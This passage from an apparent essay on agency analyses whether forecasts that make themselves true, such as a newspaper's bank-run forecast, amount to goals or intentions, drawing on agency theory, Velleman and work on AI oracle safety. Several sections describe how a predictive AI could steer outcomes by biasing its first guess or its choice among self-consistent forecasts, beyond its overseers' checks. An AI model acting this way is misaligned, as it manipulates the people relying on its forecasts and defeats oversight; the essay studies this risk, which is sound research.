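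Like the thermostat, the copying program could count as an agent when taken together with its programmer, who presumably chose the copying rule to get accurate forecasts. Whether the test finds an agent also depends on what the investigator includes in the model, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. An investigator who left out the score would find no agent in either the reviser or the maximiser, because both keep following the chance of a run from inside the envelope.

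None of this distinguishes the reviser from the maximiser, but changing how strongly the audience reacts to forecasts does. Suppose three audiences react with different strengths, and 0.4 is the only self-consistent forecast for each. The maximiser's forecasts are calculated with the quadratic score.

| Reaction function | Reviser's forecast | Maximiser's forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| f(p) = 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
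| f(p) = 0.28 + 0.3p | 0.4 | 0.325 |
| f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p | 0.4 | 0 |

The maximiser moves further from the self-consistent forecast as its influence over readers grows. The reviser changes its forecast in response to its influence only where that influence changes which forecast would come true.

This matters for another example in *Discovering Agents*, a system that recommends content to users. Earlier researchers proposed rewarding such a system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that if the model is built from data on past users, a change in how people react to content will alter the model and therefore what the system recommends. They think the system could then be influencing people in a goal-directed way. The reviser also adapts to its readers' reactions, but this doesn't seem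 to make its influence on them goal-directed. A forecaster that used its readers as a means to something would have reason to exploit a stronger influence over them, and the reviser ignores it in all three cases.

### How well does a goal predict the forecasts?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a numerical measure of how goal-directed a system is, instead of a yes-or-no answer. The measure is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a system has a goal to the extent that assuming the goal helps predict what the system does.

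For any supposed goal, they consider a range of imaginary agents with different levels of success at achieving it. Each agent behaves as randomly as it can for its level of success, so the comparison assumes only the goal and a degree of competence. They find the agent that best predicts the real system and measure how much better it predicts than a random guess does, using the average gain in the logarithm of the probability given to the system's actual choices. A mouse that can go either towards some cheese or away from it, and goes towards it 80% of the time, scores 0.19. If it always goes towards the cheese, it scores 0.69, which is the natural logarithm of 2 and the highest possible score with two options.

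In the bank example, suppose the newspaper can print any of eleven forecasts, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The highest possible value is then the natural logarithm of 11, or about 2.40. Suppose also that the newspaper's first guess is 0.5 half of the time and 0.7 the other half. The reviser then prints 0.1 and 0.9 equally often, while the maximiser always prints 1. The values below are calculated from the definition by MacDermott and colleagues.

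| Supposed goal | Reviser | Maximiser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causing or preventing a run | 0.00 | 2.40 |
| The smallest possible gap | 1.30 | 0.40 |
| The best possible score | 0.55 | 2.40 |

The supposed goal of a zero gap predicts the reviser's behaviour best. It scores 1.30 rather than 2.40 because three of the eleven forecasts have a zero gap, and that goal doesn't indicate which of them the reviser will print. The maximiser scores 0.40 for the gap because its forecast makes the gap larger than average, and the measure counts doing reliably badly as evidence of a goal, just like doing well.

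The reviser's value of zero for runs depends on including both first guesses. If it always started at 0.5, it would always print 0.1, and its value for preventing runs would be 1.36, which looks like quite a strong preference. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their measure describes a system only in the range of situations considered, and that a spurious goal can predict behaviour well in one range and fail in another.

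The maximiser's 2.40 for causing a run is misleading for the same reason. Its best forecast for readers with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p is zero. If it faces those readers half of the time, its value for causing a run drops to about 0.09, while its value for the best score stays at 2.40. With the same mixture of readers, the reviser's value for the smallest gap rises to 1.85, because the added readers have only one self-consistent forecast and the reviser always reaches it.

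The result also depends on which variables a goal can refer to. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system that behaves predictably gets the highest value for the supposed goal of producing its own outputs. If we allowed "printing 0.1 after a first guess of 0.5 and 0.9 after 0.7" as a goal, the reviser would have that goal to the maximum degree, and the ball in syrup would have the goal of moving as it does to the same degree.

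Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise a related difficulty about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse heading for a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese or any food. Similarly, a newspaper that revises its forecast from 0.5 to 0.1 may be aiming for a 10% chance of a run, the lowest self-consistent forecast or any self-consistent forecast. Experiments can separate these possibilities. Starting from 0.7 rules out the first two, and the third still holds when the readers change. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such measures only describe how well a model fits a system, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) likewise observes that one can describe even a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill.

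Another objection is that a system may have a goal but lack the ability to achieve it. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a newer method, by Everitt and colleagues, that estimates what a system can do in controlled conditions and then checks whether it uses those abilities for the task. By this standard, the reviser shows little sign of aiming to prevent runs. It can calculate what would follow any forecast, including 0.1, but when its first guess is 0.7, it still announces 0.9.

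### Looking for a goal inside the system

Some researchers look for goals inside a system as well as in its behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an OpenAI language model move through simple grid mazes towards a goal square. When they put a useless key in the maze, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. This behaviour alone might suggest that the key was partly a goal. Arghal and colleagues then trained small programs to read the model's internal activity. The programs recovered a rough map that included the model's own position and the goal's, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map.

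We don't need such techniques for the reviser because we can read its procedure. At each step it stores the current forecast, the chance that would result from it and the difference between them. It does not store 0.1 or 0.9 until it reaches them, and it contains no ranking of futures. The maximiser has to compare the scores of the available forecasts, so it contains a ranking, in which a run that readers regard as certain comes first.

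If a system stores a goal, changing the stored goal should redirect the system. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) tests this in language models by copying internal states from one run of a model into another, at 250 of the components that seemed to carry the model's current goal. A second model then judged whether the first had switched to the other run's sub-task.

A similar experiment on the reviser would have mixed results. Changing its stored forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 makes it end at 0.9 instead of 0.1, as a change of goal might. Changing the stored forecast from 0.5 to 0.3 makes no difference to where it ends, though the reviser would have ended at 0.3 if this number were a target. The editor's adjustment of 0.05 is closer to a stored goal, because each change to it produces a matching change in the gap left when revision stops.

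*Defining AI Agents* (2026) surveys criteria for agents and summarises a test by Chiappetta and Mahari, whose evaluation of purpose also includes whether a goal remains stable when someone tries to redirect the system. The lowest level of purpose is purely reactive behaviour with no representation of a goal. The reviser belongs at that level with respect to bank runs. Someone who raised its first guess from 0.59 to 0.61 would raise the final chance of a run from 10% to 90%.

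### Can the reviser fail?

A system with a goal can fail to achieve it. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama therefore reject the idea that goals are simply attractors, though their own theory describes goals as a special kind of attractor. If a system's goal were whatever state it ended in, the main goal of every living thing would be to die, and no system could ever make a mistake.

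Research on navigation shows how attractors and goals can differ. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) examines systems trained to reach a given square on a grid. From any starting square, such a system eventually reaches the goal, gets stuck on another square or goes round in a loop. The last two count as failures because somebody specified the goal beforehand. Nobody specified 0.1 or 0.9 as a goal for the newspaper, so it can't fail to reach them, though it can fail to reach a gap of zero, as the traffic service does.

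Barandiaran and Rama require three things of goal-directed behaviour, concerning how it starts, how it proceeds and how it ends.

The initiation test requires the goal to shape the behaviour from an early stage. Someone who finds a 50-euro note on a walk wasn't walking in order to find it, although picking it up is goal-directed. Similarly, nothing in the revision from 0.5 refers beforehand to the 10% chance of a run. The gap, however, shapes every step from the first.

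**Modulation** requires that a system can compensate for disturbances and try another way when something blocks it. The reviser compensates for small changes to its forecast near 0.1 and 0.9, but it can't try another way. When full revision makes the traffic forecast swing back and forth, the service doesn't take smaller steps or change its method.

The **termination** test requires that success lead the system on to something else, and that failure lead it to adjust, switch strategy or give up. Barandiaran and Rama exclude blind repetition, such as that of a broken washing machine that keeps running the same programme. The traffic service also repeats itself blindly. The newspaper does stop when revision succeeds, but they would not accept that alone as evidence, since a robot may halt merely because it has reached the end of its instructions.

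*Mistakes in action*, by Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), also makes the possibility of mistakes central, and explains how they arise. Organisms start and stop actions in response to markers that usually indicate the relevant condition but can be misleading. For example, blood platelets react to a short sequence of amino acids on a protein that an injury exposes, rather than to the injury itself. The reviser's marker for stopping is a calculated gap of zero, which rounding can produce when the actual gap isn't zero. Stopping then is a mistake in Hill and colleagues' sense if the standard is a forecast that comes true.

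The source of that standard is a problem for the reviser. Barandiaran and Rama derive it from an organism's need to maintain itself, and think a machine fails only by its designers' standards. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on the theory of agency, similarly contrasts goals that an outside observer gives to a machine with those that an organism generates by keeping itself going. A newspaper's program loses nothing if its forecasts are wrong. But requiring goals to come from self-maintenance would also rule out the maximiser, and presumably every chess engine, so the objection is not specific to revision.

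A programmer could meet the other requirements. Suppose the newspaper checked after each revision whether the gap had shrunk, and if not, tried a smaller step or the opposite direction. From a first guess of 0.61 it would then reach 0.6, and the traffic service, with the same check, would reach 0.5. There would be a much stronger case that such a forecaster was pursuing a gap of zero. The newspaper would still have no preference about runs, although its forecast would leave the bank with a 60% chance of a run instead of 90%.

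### Verdicts

The middle columns show how each candidate for the reviser's goal does on the tests, and the last column shows the same for the maximiser and its score.

| Test | Reviser: a particular chance of a run | Reviser: a gap of zero | Maximiser: the best score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same end from different starts | No, 0.1 or 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Recovery after readers change | No | Yes | Yes, it finds the new best score |
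| Correction is a separate part | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adjustable reference value | No | Yes | No |
| Steady progress | Yes, but so does the ball in syrup | No, the gap can grow tenfold | Not applicable, it compares all forecasts at once |
| Adaptation serves the goal (Kenton and colleagues) | No | Only if it consults a score for accuracy | Yes |
| Predictive value, out of 2.40 (MacDermott and colleagues) | 0.00 for causing or preventing a run | 1.30 | 2.40 |
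| Goal found inside the system | No | Yes, as a comparison | Yes, as a ranking |
| Initiation, modulation and termination (Barandiaran and Rama) | Fails at initiation | Passes initiation, partly passes modulation, fails termination | Fails termination, since nothing follows from failure |

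## Can a forecast that makes itself true be an intention?

A newspaper that revises its forecast of a bank run shows no sign of wanting a run or wanting to prevent one. But a purpose may not require a want separate from the forecast. A man who has decided to buy butter also expects to buy it, and some philosophers think the decision is simply that expectation. Some neuroscientists hold a related view of how the brain moves the body. If they are right, a forecast that makes itself true might already be a purpose.

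### The shopping list and the detective

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man going round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical, but they differ in what counts as a mistake. If the man's list includes butter and he comes home with margarine, his mistake is in what he bought, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the detective should correct his list.

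Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief should match the world, as the detective's list should match what the man buys, whereas the world should match an intention, as what the man buys should match his own list.

A self-consistent forecast seems to fit the world in both directions. In the bank-run example of Oesterheld and colleagues, if a newspaper announces a 90% chance of a run, the chance becomes 90%. The forecast matches the world, as the detective's list does, but the world matches the forecast partly because the newspaper announced it. While the two agree, nothing shows whether the forecast is like the detective's list or the shopper's.

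During revision, though, the forecast and the chance of a run disagree. If the newspaper's first guess is 0.7, the chance of a run would be about 0.72, so the newspaper changes its forecast to 0.72. It does the same at every later step. It treats its forecast as the detective treats his list, and it stops at 0.9 only because the forecast then matches the chance of a run.

### Velleman's view of intention

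The philosopher J. David Velleman thinks that a belief can also function as an intention. *Velleman on Intention* (Holton, 2009) quotes his definition of intentions as "self-fulfilling expectations that are motivated by a desire for their fulfillment". The person must also understand that the expectation has both features.

Holton uses the case of an insomniac to explain why an intention requires a desire. The man believes he won't fall asleep, the belief keeps him awake, and he knows that it does. His expectation fulfils itself, but we wouldn't say he intends to stay awake. If he held the belief because he wanted to stay awake, it would be much more plausible to call it an intention.

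Velleman holds that intentions in general are driven by a desire to know what one is doing. A shopper who expects to buy butter would lose track of what he was doing if he bought something else, so this desire gives him a motive to buy butter. Bratman (1999), in *Cognitivism about Practical Reason*, traces the theory to the observation that people usually know what they are doing, and roughly why, without having to watch themselves and infer their motives.

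In *Self to Self*, Velleman (2020) extends the idea to character. A person's belief that they are interested in jazz can help make itself true, but a belief that they are Napoleon never will. In forecasting terms, the reaction function rises in the jazz case and stays flat at zero in the Napoleon case.

A forecaster that wants only to be accurate has much in common with Velleman's agent. Its basic motive is to know something. It drops 0.7 because that forecast would not come true if announced, and keeps 0.9 because that one would. It also has a version of what Velleman calls epistemic freedom. Holton explains in *Free Will XV* that a person can sometimes affirm any of several incompatible statements about the future and be right whichever one he affirms. Similarly, the newspaper could announce 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 and be right.

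According to *Velleman's spandrel*, Velleman also thinks of the will as an undesigned by-product of curiosity, which drives a creature to understand its surroundings, and self-awareness, through which it realises its own behaviour is part of what there is to understand. If a system built to predict everything around it learned that its forecasts were among the causes of what it predicted, it would have something like both. *Velleman's spandrel* objects that this leaves out what curiosity and self-awareness are for, since knowledge would hardly have helped creatures survive unless it changed what they did.

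The comparison with the newspaper fails because the depositors, not the newspaper, make its expectation true. The shopper reaches for the butter himself, and his desire to know what he is doing causes him to do it. The depositors queue because they are afraid for their savings, not because the newspaper wants to be accurate. At most, the newspaper's own action is printing the number.

Perhaps the newspaper, then, intends to print 0.9 and merely foresees the run. Ratoff (2023), in *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason*, gives the example of a party guest who tells a risqué joke, knowing that it will offend the prudish host. The guest intends to tell the joke but only foresees the offence. The newspaper's case is slightly different, because the guest would tell the same joke if the host didn't mind, whereas the newspaper prints 0.9 only because of the chance of a run that would follow.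 But this chance matters to the newspaper as the shopper's purchases matter to the detective. If printing 0.9 would not produce a 90% chance of a run, the newspaper looks for another number, not for another way to produce that chance.

Even if a forecast counted as an intention, it might not be a goal. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* notes that Velleman distinguishes an intention, which is what someone has decided on, from the person's goal in acting. For example, a patient may decide to have a tooth out when her goal is to stop the pain. On this reading, the newspaper could decide on 0.9 with accuracy as its only goal.

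### Objections and replies

In *Intention as Faith*, Langton (2004) compares intentions, as Velleman understands them, with a kind of faith that makes itself true. Her example, from the philosopher William James, is a climber who can escape from a ledge only by a dangerous leap and has no evidence that he can make it. Whether he believes he will succeed or fail, he will be right, because confidence would steady him enough to make the leap, while doubt would make him hesitate until he is exhausted and falls.

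One of two worries that Holton attributes to Langton is whether people can form beliefs in this way at all. Suppose a box contains a card of whatever colour you believe it to be. Any answer would be right, but it is hard to believe that the card is green just because believing it would make it so. A reviser would not have this difficulty. If the chance that the card was green always equalled the forecast, the reaction function would be f(p) = p, every forecast would be self-consistent, and the reviser would report its first guess. A person without a first guess has nowhere to start, whereas the climber can start from his desire to reach the other side. Velleman's definition also requires a desire.

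The other worry is whether people should form such beliefs even if they can, since a belief ought to fit the facts and this one comes before the facts that would support it. Velleman replies that an intention represents its content as true, and that the mind will revise it if enough evidence turns up against it. He thinks these features are enough to make it a belief, although he cares more about the features than the label. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of wishful thinking, but it also means that intentions are not completely fixed, since a shopper who finds every shop closed stops expecting to buy butter.

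Langton also argues that the theory makes people wrong about their own motives. If you asked a shopper whether she put the butter in the basket in order to know what she was doing, she would probably say no. Velleman compares the desire for self-knowledge to the aim of avoiding pain, which guides how we move without our thinking about it. Langton finds the comparison unconvincing, because someone who learns that she was avoiding pain may well agree that she was. The shopper would reject the motive that Velleman gives her, even when it was pointed out to her. Velleman admits that philosophers find this part of his theory far-fetched, and cites research by social psychologists to support it.

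This last objection matters less for a forecaster, because Velleman's motive may suit forecasters better than it suits shoppers. It is odd to say that people buy butter in order to be right about what they are doing, but ordinary to say that a newspaper revises a forecast in order to be right.

Bratman denies that intending to do something requires believing that one will do it. Holton mentions two of Bratman's examples. A man can intend to move a fallen tree while doubting that he is strong enough, and an absent-minded person can intend to stop at a bookstore without being at all sure of remembering.

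*Two teleological creation myths* recounts Velleman's 2007 reply that this leaves much of Bratman's own theory unexplained. Bratman thinks intentions must be consistent with one another because they help people plan and coordinate. Velleman objects that if someone has no view about whether he will carry out an intention, it is unclear why his other plans must fit with it. *Two teleological creation myths* considers this reply exaggerated, because Bratman accepts that an intention normally supports the belief that one will succeed, and someone in doubt can plan for both success and failure.

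Another of Velleman's arguments is stronger there. Some intentions seem to have no use in planning. A voter may need to start thinking about an election early, but deciding before she enters the booth has no practical benefit and makes her less willing to reconsider. Velleman suggests that she may be uncomfortable not knowing what she will do. Wanting to know would then be a reason to decide.

Doubt is a particular problem when the forecast is a probability. Holton suggests that a partial belief might go with a partial intention. If so, a newspaper that forecasts a 40% chance of a run would partly intend a run and, more strongly, intend that there be no run. A better question is whether the newspaper intends the 40% chance itself, as the organiser of a raffle might intend each ticket to have a 1% chance of winning.

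### Predictions that move muscles

Neuroscientists who work on active inference also treat some predictions as commands. On this theory, an agent's preferences are predictions about what it will sense, and its actions make those predictions come true. Parr, Ramstead and Friston apply the theory to movement in *Priors and proprioceptive predictions*. Suppose a woman reaches for a glass. Her brain predicts the signals her muscles would send if her arm were already moving towards the glass. These predictions travel down to the spinal cord, where the difference between them and the muscles' actual signals drives the nerve cells that make the muscles contract. The contraction brings the signals into line with the prediction, and once they match, the net force is zero.

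The prediction is therefore wrong until the reflex makes it right. The prediction works like the reference value in the control systems Powers described. Parr and colleagues consider active inference largely compatible with his theory, though they note that other researchers disagree.

On this theory, the brain can resolve a mismatch between a prediction and the senses by changing the prediction, which is perception, or the body can resolve it by changing what it senses, which is action. In a reflex, the brain's confidence in the prediction controls how strongly the muscles respond to a mismatch.

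Parr and colleagues mention Ouija boards, whose users push a pointer from letter to letter without realising it. Expecting a movement strongly enough can cause it. But someone who believes a spirit is moving the pointer doesn't seem to intend the message. So a prediction can control a person's muscles without being that person's intention.

Ratoff faces a similar problem because he reduces practical reasoning entirely to prediction. On his account, someone who intends to eat a burrito predicts that she will eat one and works backwards to the likely causes. She infers that she will walk to a food truck, then that her muscles will contract in a certain sequence, and this last prediction makes them contract. But if a scientist is about to stimulate her arm with electricity, she can predict the twitch without intending it. Ratoff answers, following Velleman and others, that an intention must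 also represent itself as the cause of the action. She expects the scientist to cause the twitch, just as the Ouija user thinks the spirit moves the pointer.

The newspaper comes close to passing this test. Its reaction function is a model of what its own forecast will cause, so it knows that a forecast of 0.9 would come true partly because of the announcement. But the newspaper changes its prediction and has no step like the reflex, which keeps the woman's muscles working until her prediction is true.

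### Which one gives way?

In the bank run example, this is the main difference between an intention and a forecast that merely comes true. To intend a 90% chance of a run, a newspaper would have to keep that figure fixed and change the world to match it.

Suppose two newspapers are about to announce a 0.9 chance of a run on the bank when the government guarantees some of the bank's deposits. The guarantee halves the chance of a run after any forecast, so announcing 0.9 would now produce a chance of only 0.45. The first newspaper revises its forecast as usual, while the second keeps 0.9 and adds alarming articles to the edition, each of which raises the chance by 0.15.

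| Steps after the guarantee | First newspaper: forecast | First newspaper: chance of a run | Second newspaper: forecast | Second newspaper: chance of a run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Both newspapers end with an accurate forecast, but the first leaves the bank with about a 4% chance of a run and the second leaves it with a 90% chance. If a rival bank then failed and raised the chance to 98%, the second newspaper would presumably print something reassuring to bring it back to 90%.

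The second newspaper's forecast also has the two features that philosophers following Bratman expect of an intention, as Ratoff explains. It controls what the newspaper does, and it leads the newspaper to work out means, which here are the articles. The first newspaper could have printed the same articles, but nothing in its procedure would lead it to consider them.

Holding a forecast fixed isn't enough to make it an intention. A newspaper that printed 0.9 every week out of habit would be right before the guarantee and badly wrong afterwards, and it would do nothing about either. An intention can also be abandoned, as the closed shops show. But the shopper who wants butter will try a second shop before giving up, whereas the first newspaper abandons 0.9 at the first sign of a mismatch.

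There are also cases in between. Suppose, for simplicity, that readers react to articles but not to changes in the forecast, and that the newspaper closes a share w of the 0.45 gap by lowering its forecast and the rest by printing articles. The forecast and the chance then meet at 0.9 − 0.45w, which is 0.45 if the newspaper only lowers its forecast (w = 1) and 0.9 if it only prints articles (w = 0). A newspaper with w = 1/3 would end at 0.75, and its forecast seems to be partly a prediction and partly an intention.

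A desire for accuracy could lead to either kind of behaviour. Before publication, changing the number is usually the easier way to be right. But if the guarantee came after the newspaper had printed 0.9, the forecaster could no longer change the number, and only the articles could make the forecast accurate. A forecaster that took account of all its effects on its score might then start printing them, but the reviser would not, because it ignores those effects.

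### How far ahead does the model reach?

Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, propose a different way to separate kinds of goal-directedness. They start from free energy, a quantity that sets an upper limit on how surprising a system's observations are, given its model of the world. They think that many self-organising systems, including the weather, behave as if they were minimising free energy at each moment. Some systems also have models that extend into the future, and can infer the consequences of actions they haven't taken. These systems can plan by minimising the free energy they expect later, which is why, on this view, people can have goals but the weather can't.

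By this measure, a newspaper that revises in public has hardly any depth, since it responds only to what has already happened. One that revises in private has more, because it considers announcements it never makes. A computer model of next week's weather may predict further ahead, but it doesn't predict the effects of its own output.

This kind of depth may be necessary for planning, but a system can have it without having a plan. Beni and Friston describe goals as intended future states that may or may not come about. The reviser considers many possible futures without intending any of them beforehand, and settles on the one its model predicts. If that prediction turns out to be wrong, the reviser doesn't try to make it come true.

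The two criteria therefore give different results. A spinal reflex meets only the criterion of holding a prediction fixed, because it looks almost no distance ahead. The private reviser looks ahead but holds no prediction fixed, so it meets only the other. A newspaper that chose alarming articles for their effect on the bank would meet both.

### Announcing the endpoint at once

Suppose a newspaper's first guess at the chance of a bank run is 0.7, and it can foresee how it would revise that guess. If it published a revision each week, it would take twelve weeks to reach about 0.89. Instead, it announces 0.9 in the first week. Depositors would see a forecast that never changed and events that came to match it, which looks much more like an intention than twelve weeks of corrections would. Announcing 0.9 immediately is also worse for the bank in the first week, because the chance of a run is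 then 90% instead of about 72%.

On Velleman's view, the forecast is closer to an intention when the newspaper foresees its effect. The newspaper then adopts 0.9 knowing that doing so will make it true, and does so because it wants to be right. But it is still deciding only what to print. It expects the run but does nothing further to cause it, and it doesn't want the run, just as the insomniac doesn't want to stay awake.

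For Beni and Friston, it matters what the newspaper has foreseen. If it would otherwise have revised in public, it has looked twelve weeks ahead and chosen an action that avoids a series of wrong forecasts. This is planning, and the goal is probably accuracy. If it would have revised in private anyway, foreseeing all thirty steps does not mean it has looked further ahead, because every step is a calculation about the same Friday's readers.

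If what matters is whether the newspaper would revise its forecast to fit the facts, publishing the endpoint immediately makes no difference. The newspaper still corrected its forecast in private and would correct it again if the facts changed. An observer could test this by having the government announce its guarantee the evening before publication. A newspaper that was only predicting would print 0.04 the next morning, while one that intended a 90% chance would print 0.9 along with three alarming articles.

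## If several forecasts would come true, is picking one a preference?

In the bank-run example, any of the forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would be correct if the newspaper printed it, but the newspaper can print only one. If it cares only about accuracy, it has no reason to prefer any of them. Whatever determines its choice also determines how likely a run is. So even a forecaster with no goal for the bank might need something like a goal to choose a forecast.

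### The argument from several answers

Heitzig makes this argument about AI oracles. He thinks self-consistency is a problem because it usually allows several answers, and "choosing among them is an act". The system has to choose by some rule other than accuracy. Since each answer brings about its own outcome, whatever controls that rule also controls the outcome, and he fears that a capable system could learn to bias the choice.

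Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) raise a similar worry in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* about which questions to ask. They think the worst questions are those where an oracle can make an unlikely possibility likely just by giving it as the answer. In such cases, the oracle determines the outcome more than it describes it.

"Usually" may be too strong. With the calmer readers, the newspaper always ends up at 0.4, so it has nothing to choose. The argument applies to audiences that react strongly, such as frightened depositors or investors who watch one another.

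Expected score can sometimes break the tie. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, imagine an oracle with two self-consistent forecasts for an event, 80% and 30%. Their expected quadratic scores are 0.68 and 0.58, so an oracle that picked the better-scoring one would announce 80%. An oracle that only reported its estimates truthfully would have no preference between them and would need another tiebreaker, such as taking whichever it found first. In the bank-run example, expected score can't break the tie because 0.1 and 0.9 both score 0.82. Ideally the oracle would choose the forecast that is better for people, but Rubi and Johannes point out that this brings back the problem of giving an AI the right values, which oracles were supposed to avoid.

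Abram Demski, who invented the imaginary Predict-O-Matic, thinks it matters a lot whether a system searches explicitly for self-consistent forecasts. In a comment on Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), he argues that an explicit search creates "handles" on the world. A program that has found 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 has a list of futures, and it can bring about any of them by printing the number. Its designers then have to decide how it selects from the list, even if they only tell it to select at random. A program that doesn't search explicitly has no such list, but it still has to print a forecast. It may settle on a self-consistent one anyway, or it may stay wrong forever, like the traffic service.

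By this standard the reviser has no handles, because it holds only one forecast at a time. But Demski adds that the distinction is not sharp. Suppose a man often asks a predictor what he will do next, and often does what it predicts. The predictor learns his habits, especially which predictions he is most likely to follow, and his behaviour becomes more regular. They settle into a routine that neither searched for. If the predictor began to anticipate this process, it would predict the routine straight away, and some of the search for a self-consistent forecast would then happen inside the predictor.

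### Starting points, rules and coin tosses

Selecting one thing from several doesn't always take a preference. In *Picking vs. Choosing*, Sunstein describes how the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished the two. People choose when their preferences determine what they take, and they pick when they are indifferent, as a shopper may be between two identical cartons of milk. A forecaster that cares only about accuracy could pick 0.1 over 0.9 in the same way, even though which forecast it picks matters a great deal to other people.

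To tell whether a selection expresses a preference of the forecaster's, we can ask who set the factors that decided it and whether the forecaster could have influenced them.

The reviser's first guess determines where it ends, so if that guess came from somewhere else, the reviser doesn't seem to have chosen its endpoint. For example, an editor might enter the share of similar banks that have had runs in the past. But an AI system would often produce its own first guess, which training can shape like any other output. A system that favoured runs would only have to start slightly above 0.6 and wouldn't have to tamper with the revisions.

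An investigator could test for a preference by giving the system the same evidence about two banks whose depositors react differently, so that the border between the basins is at 0.6 for one bank and 0.4 for the other. If the system's first guess only estimates what would happen without a forecast, it should be the same for both banks. If the guess moved to stay on the same side of the border, that would be good evidence of a preference.

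Suppose the editor has the program find every self-consistent forecast and print the lowest, which is 0.1. That choice reflects the editor's preference, just as a thermostat's setting of 20 degrees reflects the preference of whoever set the dial. The preference may not be about banks. Suppose the newspaper instead forecasts the chance that the bank gets through the week without a run, and readers treat a 10% chance of that as a 90% chance of a run. The self-consistent forecasts are then 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. The program still prints 0.1, but a run is now 90% likely. A program that selected for the bank's safety would have switched to 0.9. Rewording the question is therefore an easy way to distinguish a tendency to pick low numbers from a preference about the world.

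The editor's rule also depends on a list that the program supplies. If the program left 0.1 off the list, it would print 0.6, which would come true. Nobody would discover that 0.1 would also have come true, because nobody announced it. Heitzig lists as an open problem that an oracle's estimates of how people would react to the reports it doesn't make are never checked against an outcome. Designs such as that of Bengio and colleagues, in which separate code selects among self-consistent forecasts by audited criteria, have the same problem if those criteria rely on the predictor's own estimates.

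A coin toss may seem to avoid preferences altogether. Stone, in *The Concept of Picking*, separates picking from selection by a formal lottery, and the difference matters here. A shopper who takes the nearest carton has picked it, whereas someone who installs a lottery has decided to let the lottery settle things, possibly for good reasons. They also have to decide what the lottery is. In the bank-run example, these three would all count as random:

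| Random procedure | Overall chance of a run |
| --- | --- |
| Draw a first guess evenly from 0 to 1, then revise | 42% |
| Toss a fair coin between 0.1 and 0.9 | 50% |
| Draw evenly from 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 | 53% |

Choosing a forecast by random draw expresses no preference if someone else set the procedure and the forecaster can't predict the result or request another draw. If the forecaster learned the odds for each forecast in training, those odds could be biased, like any other learned behaviour.

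Choosing at random may also do harm. *Randomization vs. Selection* finds that it does no harm between options a person values equally, but that doing it systematically between options the person can't compare may lead to a series of decisions that loses money. For a forecaster interested only in accuracy, 0.1 and 0.9 are equally good, so it loses nothing by tossing a coin. For the depositors, though, the coin is much worse than a rule that always gives 0.1.

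These replies rebut the claim that picking is already a preference, but not Heitzig's weaker claim that a capable system could learn to exploit a rule for picking. Each reply holds only while the system can't influence what determines the pick, whether that is the starting point, the rule and its inputs, or the odds. Heitzig would prefer to leave the oracle no choice between forecasts.

### Answering with a set of probabilities

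His proposal is for the oracle to report a set of probabilities instead of one number. In his example of the founder who asks about her start-up, the chance of success is 0.4 if the oracle refuses to answer. This is the baseline. If the oracle announces a single number p, the chance becomes

f(p) = p − (25/36)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(3p + 1).

So 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are self-consistent, and 0.8 is the border between the basins of the other two.

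When the forecast is a set, Heitzig assumes that the founder looks at its lowest and highest values and finds a wide spread unsettling, which pulls the chance back towards the baseline of 0.4. If the range has midpoint m and width w, the chance becomes (1 − 0.6w) f(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

Heitzig requires a self-consistent set to contain exactly those chances that could result if a reader narrowed the answer down and acted on just part of it, or on none of it. Requiring only that the chance after announcing the set lie somewhere in the set would be too weak. The set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 would both qualify, so the oracle would again have to choose. The full range from 0 to 1 would also always qualify, even though it gives no information.

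One can build such a set from nothing. The figures for the first three rounds are calculated from his formulas.

1. Begin with an empty answer. The founder has nothing to act on, and the chance is 0.4, so 0.4 goes into the set.
2. She could now act on 0.4, which would make the chance 0.31. The set becomes 0.31 and 0.4.
3. She could act on 0.31 alone, which gives 0.23, or on both values together, which gives 0.27. The set becomes 0.23, 0.27, 0.31 and 0.4.
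4. Continue in the same way, and include any value that the results approach ever more closely, such as 0.1.

The procedure ends at the smallest set that meets the requirement, called the least fixed point. The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that this set exists. The theorem applies to any operation on sets whose output never loses members when its input gains them. The operation here takes a set and returns every chance that acting on some part of it could produce. Adding to the set keeps all its existing parts, so the operation still returns every chance it returned before.

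To prove this, we call a set sealed if applying the operation to it returns only values in the set. The range from 0 to 1 is sealed, so at least one sealed set exists. The overlap of all sealed sets is also sealed, because it lies inside each of them, and so does whatever the operation returns from it. The operation can't remove anything from the overlap either, because the result would be a smaller sealed set, and the overlap is the smallest. So the operation leaves the overlap unchanged.

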